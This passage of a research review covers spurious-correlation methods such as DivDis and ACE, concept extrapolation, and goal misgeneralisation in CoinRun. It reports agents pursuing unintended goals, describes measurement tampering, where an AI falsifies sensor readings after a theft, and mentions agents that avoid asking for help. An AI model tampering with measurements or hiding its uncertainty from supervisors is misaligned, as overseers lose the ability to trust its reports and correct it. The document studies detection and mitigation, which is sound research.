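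Labelling a random sample is simpler and can happen before training, because the choice of examples doesn't depend on the heads. But it wastes labels on examples where all the heads agree.

A person can also choose a head without labelling any data, by inspecting what each head relies on, as with the gradient maps of Teney's team. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to the images that pair a digit with a vehicle. Both heads predicted the same label for a training image, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle.

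This works less well when the spurious feature is hard to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on known artefacts and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially for an artefact like a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input could also wrongly suggest that the model relied on a spurious feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some of them. DivDis makes the task easier in one respect, because the user can compare two contrasting maps for hints about the alternatives. But if one head relied on blur and the other on the shape of the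 animal, both maps might highlight the same region.

All three approaches keep one head. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) instead kept every head in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* and used a few labels to weight them.

### How many labels the choice needs

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues bound the number of random labels needed to choose the best head. Suppose there are N heads, and the best one's error rate on the target data is lower than the second best's by Δ. To choose the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

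m = 2 · (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error.

With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points between the best head and the next, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 36 labels. With 20 heads it gives 54, so adding heads requires few extra labels. The size of the gap matters much more. If it is only 10 points, two heads require 877 labels, though choosing the second-best head would then do less harm.

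The bound is conservative. When one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, one label for a cross-type example is enough to identify the intended head, and five random labels from a balanced set include at least one such example 97% of the time.

Enumeration could need a million labels for a million rules, whereas this formula gives 141 for a million heads with a gap of 50 points. But enumeration has to avoid every mistake on any sequence of inputs, while this bound allows a 5% chance of choosing wrongly and assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the target data. A 50-point gap between the best two of a million heads is also unrealistic, since many heads would be nearly the same. The bound covers only the choice of the best available head, which may still be bad.

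### Tests with complete correlation

The main test was on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The exceptions are 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Lee and colleagues removed these 240 images, so that the background predicted every remaining label. They used the original validation set, roughly 1,200 images, as unlabelled data.

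Each method in this comparison trained two hypotheses. Worst-group accuracy is a method's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney's team | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing a member with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row applies the same choosing step as DivDis to two independently trained models, and gains only 1.2 points over the ordinary ensemble. Presumably both models relied on the background, so choosing between them helped little. The improvement in DivDis therefore comes from training the heads to differ.

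Lee and colleagues also removed the exceptions from other datasets. They made four tasks from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that McCoy's group used under the name MNLI, the spurious feature was the presence of negation words such as "never", which often mark a contradiction. For comparison, Lee's group ran Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains a network to do well on the group it does worst on.

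| Dataset | What the label means | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
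| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Group DRO was at a disadvantage because it gives more weight to rare groups, and the training data no longer contained any. Lee and colleagues include it only as a simple baseline. DivDis still did worse than both Group DRO and ordinary training when the label was wavy hair. Ordinary training averaged 87.0% on the target data in that task, which suggests that it had already learned to use the hair. Training two heads to make different predictions reduced the average to 80.6%.

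#### Four labels against 128

They also varied the number of labelled target examples from 4 to 128 on the Waterbirds and CelebA tasks. One competing method added these examples to the ordinary training data. The other trained a network in the usual way and then retrained its last layer on the target examples. DivDis with four labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

DivDis needs so few labels because it uses them only to choose between two trained classifiers, whereas the other methods used theirs to train a new one. However, the comparison does not account for the unlabelled target images that DivDis also trained on and the other methods did not use. It shows how DivDis can save labels when unlabelled data are plentiful, but is less relevant when target data are themselves hard to find.

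#### Digits and vehicles

The images from Shah's group, which have a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck, are a harder test because the digit is much easier to learn than the vehicle. DivDis classified the vehicles with more than 75% accuracy when given unlabelled images in which digits and vehicles varied independently. Ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT (another method for improving worst-group accuracy) did no better than guessing. Labelling the one image on which the heads disagreed most was enough to identify the vehicle head, while labelling randomly chosen images worked with 32 labels.

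Lee and colleagues then added cross-type examples to the training data in increasing proportions. As the training data came to resemble the target data, DivDis and ordinary training reached similar accuracy, which is expected if DivDis helps by resolving an ambiguity.

### Tumours at an unseen hospital

Any spurious features in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, come from differences between hospitals, such as how each one prepares and scans its slides, rather than from deliberate design. Lee and colleagues trained on 455,954 labelled images and on 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data.

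DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images. The next best method that used unlabelled images was Noisy Student, which trains a network on labels guessed by an earlier network. It reached 86.7%, and four others scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis had the advantage of extra labels, which it used to choose a head, and D-BAT scored slightly higher in its own experiments. The result still shows that DivDis works on a large dataset with natural variation. It is less clear what the heads learned to tell apart, because there is no known pair of features to check them against, as there is with birds and backgrounds.

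### The weak result on CelebA

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on the original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which keep the rare groups in the training data. In the original CelebA task, the label is whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The comparison figures come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced JTT. JTT trains a network briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

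Each method has settings to tune, such as λ₁ and λ₂ for DivDis. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the experimenters tuned these settings for worst-group accuracy and when they tuned them for average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
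| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On CelebA, DivDis scored 26 points lower than JTT when both were tuned with group labels. It scored only about eight points higher than ordinary training, which reached 47.2% in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

The composition of the dataset may explain this. A rule that calls every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be wrong on 45% of the training images, so the labels already rule it out. The more serious alternative to "blond" is "blond woman", which is wrong only on the 1,387 images of blond men, less than 1% of the 162,770 training images. If the unlabelled faces have the same composition, these two rules have a mutual information of 0.37 nats, compared with 0.42 for two copies of the "blond" rule. The penalty is therefore almost as large for the pair that most needs separating as it is for duplicates, and it pushes the heads towards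 some other difference.

Waterbirds doesn't have this problem. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation set, which they note was possible only because they made the images themselves. DivDis used these validation images as its unlabelled data, so bird and background were independent in that data. According to the group counts in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), 599 of the images show a bird against the background usually paired with the other type. In CelebA's training set, by contrast, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021).

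DivDis does better in the other columns. When tuned without group labels, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, while DivDis lost five on Waterbirds and none on CelebA. Group labels are available only if someone has already identified the spurious feature, so JTT's best results depend on knowing that feature in advance. Lee and colleagues also found that the DivDis settings with the best accuracy on held-out training data tended to have the best worst-group accuracy on the target data. A designer can therefore tune λ₁ and λ₂ without target labels, although choosing between the heads still requires new information.

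A method's good score on one of these datasets is weak evidence that it will do well on the other. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the published results of many methods and found only a mild correlation between their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between Waterbirds and a third dataset, NICO++, was negative.

### What the designer supplies

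DivDis finds the alternative feature without anyone telling the network to consider birds separately from backgrounds or marking which unlabelled images contain a conflict. It also selects the images to ask about. But its designer has to provide several things that make this possible.

The method's most important requirement is unlabelled data in which the features do not always occur together. One experiment used chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many patients with the condition already had a chest drain, a tube that treats it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain and half did not. This requires someone to know that drains matter and to identify them. Even with this help, for patients without a drain, the chosen head's score for ranking diseased cases above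 healthy ones rose only from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For patients with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902.

The designer also chooses the number of heads. Lee and colleagues used two in most experiments, which matched the number of features they had in mind. They describe using the correct number of heads as crucial on the collages from Teney's team, where four tiles predict the label.

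| Hypotheses | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis with 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis with 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Best possible | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every tile, but the best head for vehicles was barely above chance. If the designer had meant the vehicle, no number of labels could have picked out a good classifier from those four heads. DivDis did handle larger images better than the gradient penalty. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, 16 models with the gradient penalty learned almost nothing except the digit, while four DivDis heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing.

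The expected label frequencies matter less. A designer who expects the same frequencies as in training can take them from the training labels. Leaving out the frequency penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI, but made almost no difference on two of the four CelebA tasks. A wrong guess doesn't necessarily do harm either. Setting the expected share of one class as low as 0.1 still gave close to 80% on the original Waterbirds.

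DivDis needs examples of the new kind before training, so it cannot help when a finished classifier is given its first photograph of a cow on sand. It also discards the other heads once it has chosen the animal head. If the unlabelled photographs contained no plastic cows, the remaining head will classify the plastic cow outside the butcher's shop without requesting a label.

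## 2020 to 2026: concept extrapolation and agents with ambiguous goals

A classifier can mistake a plastic cow for a real one because every cow in its training photographs was both alive and cow-shaped. In 2020 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong called such cases *model splintering*: the features that together defined a concept no longer occur together in a new setting, so the old definition gives no clear answer. His remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new setting as people intended. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's company, Aligned AI, tried to build this into image classifiers and then into an agent that plays a video game.

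### How a reward comes apart

People once treated honour as a single idea covering integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. These qualities no longer go together as reliably, so a machine with the goal of rewarding honour would have to pick one.

Armstrong's worked example is simpler. A robot earns one point for each red cube. In training, every red cube is also smooth and dark, and the only other objects are blue eggs, which are furry and glow. The robot could count red objects, cubes, smooth objects or dark ones, or use any weighted sum

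R = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

All these rewards give the same total in training. Even the weights −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 fit, although they penalize redness. If the robot meets a furry, glowing red egg after training, the egg is worth α points, which could be 1, 0 or −1.

In Armstrong's terms, a reward splinters when a more detailed description of the world allows at least two simple ways of extending the reward, and they disagree. The definition requires simplicity because a contrived alternative always exists, such as counting every red object except one particular cube. But people sometimes want such an exception, as when a factory keeps one red cube on display for visitors and a sorting robot should leave it there. Armstrong gives no exact measure of simplicity or disagreement, so the definition doesn't determine which of the many rules that fit the data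 are worth telling apart.

### Why Armstrong thinks it central to alignment

Armstrong considers concept extrapolation necessary, and almost sufficient, for aligning AI. Designers have to state every goal and safety rule using an imperfect description of the world, and a capable system will eventually replace that description with a better one. A complete moral theory would avoid this problem, but nobody has one exact enough to program. People get by with partial rules, which they extend as new cases come up. Armstrong argues that an AI could do the same and would only have to handle the cases it meets.

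A splintering reward is also a useful signal that the system should be cautious or ask for feedback. Armstrong contrasts this with methods that approximate an ideal learner with a full set of hypotheses, such as KWIK. AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns probabilities to all possible programs, would move from classical to quantum physics by updating those probabilities, as it does after any observation, and its calculations would contain no signal that this change might affect its goal.

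The system can ask people what they meant when they know, but if they have never decided, asking again won't be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

The connection between splintering and unfamiliar data is looser than Armstrong first suggested. A classifier that learns to tell black cats from white dogs by colour will fail on a white cat, although its own description of the world hasn't changed. Armstrong responded that the lessons from one situation may apply to the other. That is plausible for what a system should do once it is in trouble, but prevention differs, since an engineer can watch for unusual inputs but has to prevent splintering by restricting how the system revises its own concepts. Armstrong also connected almost every problem in AI safety to splintering, and acknowledged that this isn't necessarily a good sign for the idea.

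### The tank classifier, rebuilt

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, turned the legend of the tank detector into an experiment. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it separated the two groups perfectly. They then gave it unlabelled photographs in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. When they ranked 30 of these by the classifier's confidence that each showed a tank, the ranking no longer clearly separated tanks from empty forests.

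Aligned AI's software used the unlabelled photographs to produce a second classifier, which also fitted the training labels but did not rely on brightness. To show a person the difference, the team picked the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most, one in each direction. Anyone who wanted a tank detector could see from this pair which classifier to keep.

The demonstration is hard to assess because Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures and do not explain the algorithm. When a reader asked for technical details, they replied that a paper would follow.

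### HappyFaces

Aligned AI released a public test for such methods in 2022, which it introduced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image in the HappyFaces benchmark is a photograph of a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. There are three datasets:

- In the labelled data, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD".
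- The unlabelled data contain all four combinations of face and word.
- The validation data contain the four combinations in equal numbers.

A system has to produce two classifiers from the first two datasets, one based on the expression and the other on the word. Either could be right, because the designer might have wanted to detect emotions or to read text. In use, the system would show a person one image on which the classifiers disagree, and the person would label it. Aligned AI points out that this label is more useful than an ordinary one, since it clarifies the system's goal as well as how to classify that image.

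Images in which the word and the face conflict are called cross-type examples, and their share of the unlabelled data is the mix rate. The benchmark measures success by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of test images, and by the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%. The eventual aim is a system that detects the ambiguity from a single image.

#### Why 0.75 is the starting point

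A score of 75% on HappyFaces does not show that the two classifiers have learned different features. If both learn to read the word, and the four combinations of word and expression are equally common, the text classifier scores 100% and the expression classifier scores 50%, which averages 75%. Two classifiers that are right whenever the word and expression agree, but guess when they conflict, also average 75%.

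Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores cover about 70% and 61% of the distance from 0.75 to a perfect score. Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, which tends to work best when about half the images are cross-type. The benchmark's scoring range therefore suits a method tuned for low mix rates, and Aligned AI had tuned one variant of its method for them. Testing low mix rates is still reasonable, since a system in use may see few examples of a new kind.

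DivDis can also perform poorly at the mix rate that suits it best. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) is a public contest inspired by HappyFaces. The main task used faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them, and half of the roughly 70,000 unlabelled images were cross-type. DivDis, trained on a subset of the data, scored 64% at recognising age, while a classifier that used only the word would have scored 50%. It scored 97% on a practice dataset with hair colour in place of age. EffiSciences describe hair colour as much simpler to classify, so the difficulty of the second feature probably explains much of the gap.

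#### Is it only clustering?

One commenter objected that HappyFaces tests clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups, more than it tests how a system copes with unfamiliar data. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled data to identify the "HAPPY and smiling" and "SAD and not smiling" clusters. It could then build one classifier by giving the third cluster the first label and the fourth cluster the second, and build another by swapping them. The commenter didn't expect this simple version to perform best, because the clustering step ignores the labels, but thought that a the poor result would suggest that two classifiers are too few to cover every way a concept might split.

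The objection fairly describes the task. But clustering would still need a reason to group the images by word and expression rather than by hair or head angle, and the labelled data supply part of that reason. The proposal also fixes the number of features in advance. With four clusters, two more classifiers fit the labels, each giving both conflicting clusters the same answer. These correspond to the mixed rules for cows and camels.

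Aligned AI didn't answer the clustering point directly, but it did reply to a later remark by the same commenter. Another reader had asked what would stop contestants from cropping out the text, and was told that this would be cheating because it relies on knowing the features. The commenter said that a customer buying a safety product would want its engineers to use that kind of knowledge. Aligned AI agreed and explained that HappyFaces was a toy model of software that would help such engineers by detecting splintering in a system already in use. The commenter accepted this description.

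### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a new environment, such an agent may become incompetent, for instance by running into obstacles. It may instead remain competent but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This second failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, a term the researchers adopted from Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022).

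The main example from Langosco's team is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The programmers had specified the reward correctly, but the training levels contained nothing to distinguish the two goals.

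Langosco and colleagues formally separate the two kinds of failure by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed set of reactions. They average the first probability over possible goals and the second over possible reactions. If the first is higher and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability (lower means more likely) of 14.1 as goal-seeking and 30 as fixed reaction. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new position, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

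#### One level in fifty

When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Doing so in more levels helped further.

The kind of variety matters. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a mouse learned to go to the corner. When the team varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Also, a designer would only think to put a few coins elsewhere if they already suspected that position was the problem.

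In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training did not specify whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", so this is a failure only if the designer meant "line".

#### Two parts of one agent, two wrong goals

Langosco's agents have two parts: a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high estimates near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. Someone who inspected only the critic would therefore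 have predicted the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* criticises the term itself. A primate that becomes cleverer and invents condoms never had a concept of genetic fitness, so it cannot be extending that concept wrongly. The CoinRun agent may likewise never have learned the coin as a goal, since its critic assigns no particular value to the coin. This distinction makes little practical difference to concept extrapolation if a system can recover the missing goal from its record of rewards, as Aligned AI tried to do.

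### Letting a person choose the agent's goal

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, to the game. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and recorded which situations earned a reward and which didn't. Each record consisted of the last two images and a grey bar that showed the agent's action.
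2. The agent explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right. It saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each level and received no reward information.
3. ACE compared the new records with the old ones and produced two reward functions that fitted the training rewards. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end, the other for reaching the coin.
4. The system could show a person two images, each of a situation that one of the functions scored highly. By picking the image with the coin, the person would supply one bit of information.
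5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen function in place of a real reward.

They also trained a "prudent" agent, which did not use the human's choice. It maximised the average of the two reward functions, so it tried both to get the coin and to reach the end. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The simplest comparison was a program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They tested the three trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

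| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The team describes the final result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the gains in the last column (16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63), not the number of coins collected. The agent collected 21% more coins than the standard agent and missed 31% fewer.

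That ratio depends on the baseline. A program that always goes right dies or gets stuck more often than a trained agent, so some of each gain over it may come from skill at avoiding monsters rather than interest in the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this could explain the standard agent's entire 3.63-point gain. Langosco's team used a baseline that treated the coin as invisible and found that their agent did slightly better than one that ignored the coin entirely. The most direct measure of what ACE added is the 12.57-point difference between the standard agent and the one that used the person's choice.

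The agents' behavior in individual levels supports the claim that the goal changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent avoided some monsters, while the ACE agent ran straight to a coin near them.

#### How much the result shows

The agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. These misses could come from errors in the reconstructed reward, too little retraining, or levels that are hard for any agent. Armstrong's team did not include a comparison with an agent that received the true reward in the new levels, which would help separate these causes. With 50,000 test levels, chance variation between levels adds only about 0.2 points of uncertainty to each score. Variation between training runs could be larger, and the team gives only one score for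 each agent.

The evidence comes from one game with one known ambiguity, and ACE produced two reward functions, the same number as the goals the researchers had in mind. The paper called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it found the reward functions, so other researchers could not check how much the method depended on details of CoinRun. The title's claim of "solving" goal misgeneralisation goes well beyond this test.

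The agent also explored the new levels before anyone had settled its goal. That is harmless in a game, but a robot collecting records of an unfamiliar situation could do damage. The prudent agent doesn't need to ask which goal was meant, and it works here because going for the coin and going to the right are mostly compatible. If one hypothesis added a point for breaking a vase and the other subtracted one, the average would be zero and the agent would have no reason to protect the vase.

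### The published version of ACE

Aligned AI and its collaborators explained the algorithm two years later in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). They described a version for image and text classifiers with two possible labels, but did not repeat the CoinRun experiment.

Like DivDis, this version trains several heads to fit the labelled data. It then makes them disagree only on the unlabelled inputs where they already disagree most. With two heads and the cows and camels, a training step looks like this:

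1. For each unlabelled photograph, estimate the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", by multiplying the two heads' probabilities. Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
2. Pick the photographs with the highest probability for each pair. The designer's minimum estimate of the mix rate determines how many to pick.
3. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently, and apply no pressure on the other unlabelled photographs.

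From a batch of 64 photographs, the algorithm picks 16 for each pair of answers if the minimum mix rate is 50%, and three if it is 10%. Suppose that for one of the chosen photographs, the first head gives "cow" a probability of 0.6 and the second gives "camel" 0.7. The loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.7, or about 0.87. Raising both probabilities to 0.95 lowers it to 0.10, so training turns small initial differences between the heads into separate rules. The minimum starts at zero and increases during training, so that the heads learn something useful before they are made to disagree on many photographs.

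Daniels and colleagues prove that the two intended rules have the lowest possible loss as long as the true mix rate is at least as high as the minimum for each pair of answers. They also prove that the intended rules minimise DivDis's loss only when the two features are statistically independent in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT's loss only when the features conflict on every input. Training may still not find the intended rules, because other pairs of rules may have an equally low loss.

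The team tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlation and varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%. ACE with a minimum of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but did badly below 50%. These comparisons use average accuracy on both features, and the team used test labels to match each head to a feature.

They also used the original Waterbirds data, which include some birds on the wrong background:

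| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is that its second head learned the background much better. ACE and DivDis differ little in worst-group accuracy compared with the variation between DivDis runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. DivDis also scored higher in Lee's own experiments on these data, so the ranking may depend on how researchers tune and select the models.

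#### Setting the minimum

A designer who doesn't know the mix rate can train ACE with a range of minimums and watch the validation loss, which should get worse once the minimum exceeds the true rate. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderately strong one on more realistic images. But Daniels and colleagues chose their cut-off knowing the true mix rates and test results, and the search takes many training runs. They also warn that the heads can learn to disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the training labels.

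#### Detecting false measurements

One experiment did not need a human to choose the intended hypothesis. In *measurement tampering*, an AI makes its sensors report a good outcome when the real outcome is bad, for example by interfering with a camera after someone steals a diamond. A classifier trained on trustworthy cases could learn either "the outcome is good" or "the sensors report a good outcome". In the experiment's benchmarks, these two rules disagree only when the sensors report a good outcome and the real outcome is bad, so the head that outputs "bad" in those cases must be the one that tracks the real outcome.

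Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a computer-code task about a diamond in a vault and on a set of generated stories, using language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. About 10% of the untrusted cases were false successes. ACE did better than DivDis on both tasks, but a method that detects disagreement between individual sensors did best, scoring 0.985 and 0.961 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACE scored within about 0.01 of that method on the diamond task. ACE doesn't use the individual sensor readings, so it might be useful against an AI that always tampers with every sensor consistently, but these benchmarks don't test that case.

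### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Benjamin Plaut and collaborators have worked on agents that ask for help without first listing their possible goals. Plaut argues that designers can't cover every situation in training, and that some new situations are ambiguous however well an agent has learned. If a robot has only ever made coffee on an empty counter, nothing in its training determines whether a vase is valuable, worthless or something to remove. Plaut proposes that an agent should detect when its situation is unfamiliar or it is uncertain, then act cautiously and ask a supervisor. One person could then oversee many agents, because each would need attention only occasionally.

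Plaut accepts that an agent with bad intentions could avoid asking. Plaut presents the approach as part of training, where an agent uncertain about its goal has a reason to seek information, rather than as a way to catch a hostile system afterwards.

Plaut's group tested the idea in 2024 on CoinRun and the maze game. The agent could ask for help from a mentor, another agent that had trained in the new kind of level. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were ineffective. The agent did better with a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it.

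A likely reason is that a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle only rearranges the coin, walls and monsters seen in training, so a novelty detector can easily miss the ambiguity. The simple rule, however, works only after the agent has pursued the wrong goal for a while. In CoinRun that wastes time, but the coffee robot might break the vase before the rule works.

ACE needs records of the new situation in advance, but one answer from a person can then settle the goal for every later level. A mentor can step in without those records, but has to know what to do and may have to help repeatedly.

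#### A guarantee for agents that ask

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees depend on trying every kind of action, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be irreversible. In 2025, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell published an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophic errors. Under the assumptions of their model, they prove that, over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

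Even as the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls, the total number of requests can grow without limit. If the number of requests equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The share would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the mentor could never leave for good. KWIK instead puts a fixed limit on the number of requests, but requires stricter assumptions about which rules are possible.

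A mentor may also be unavailable or slow to reply. In another paper, Sarah Liaw and Plaut gave an algorithm that uses a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and reaches optimal performance in the limit under stronger assumptions. Plaut's group tried similar caution with language-model agents, prompting them to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Quitting can prevent an immediate mistake, but it gives the agent no information about which goal the user meant.

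## 2022 to 2026: what training for disagreement depends on

Suppose a classifier has to label ten photographs whose labels its training data don't determine, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. With two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰ or 1,024 ways to label them, and a large enough neural network can produce any of these while fitting every training label. The designer intended only one, and two heads can produce at most two. If the heads labelled the photographs at random, the chance that either got all ten right would be about 0.2%. DivDis and D-BAT often do far better, so something besides disagreement must lead their heads to the intended rule.

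Benoit and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and proved that even a large, varied collection of hypotheses can miss the intended rule completely. Take four ambiguous photographs, of which the first two show cows and the last two camels:

| Hypothesis | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 2 |
| 2 | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel | 2 |
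| 3 | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 2 |
| 4 | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| 5 | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| 6 | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 2 |
| 7 | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow | 0 |

Any two of these hypotheses disagree on at least half of the photographs, yet none does better than guessing. The same construction gives 2,047 such hypotheses for 1,024 photographs.

Disagreement can still be enough in one special case. If the first of two models is wrong on every ambiguous photograph, a second model that contradicts it on each one gets them all right. Whether this happens depends on the rule the first model learns and on the mix of unlabelled photographs.

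### Each method has its own best mix rate

Benoit and colleagues compared the D-BAT and DivDis penalties at different mix rates. D-BAT trains its models one after another, so they built a sequential version of DivDis for the comparison. Their first test used points in a square, where the intended rule separated left from right and the first model had learned to separate top from bottom. They proved that D-BAT's second model finds the intended boundary at a mix rate of 100%, and that sequential DivDis finds it at 50%.

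At a mix rate of 50%, half of the unlabelled examples resemble the training data, and D-BAT's penalty pushes the second model to contradict the first on those too. If the penalty is strong enough, the second model always predicts the opposite of the first and misclassifies the training data.

DivDis makes the two models independent, which here means that they agree on half of the unlabelled examples. At a mix rate m of at least 50%, the ordinary examples already supply agreement on a share 1 − m. The models therefore have to agree on a share

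1 − 1/(2m)

of the cross-type examples. This is zero at a mix rate of 50%, so the second model contradicts the spurious rule on all of them. At 75% it follows the spurious rule on a third of them, and at 100% on half, which is no better than guessing.

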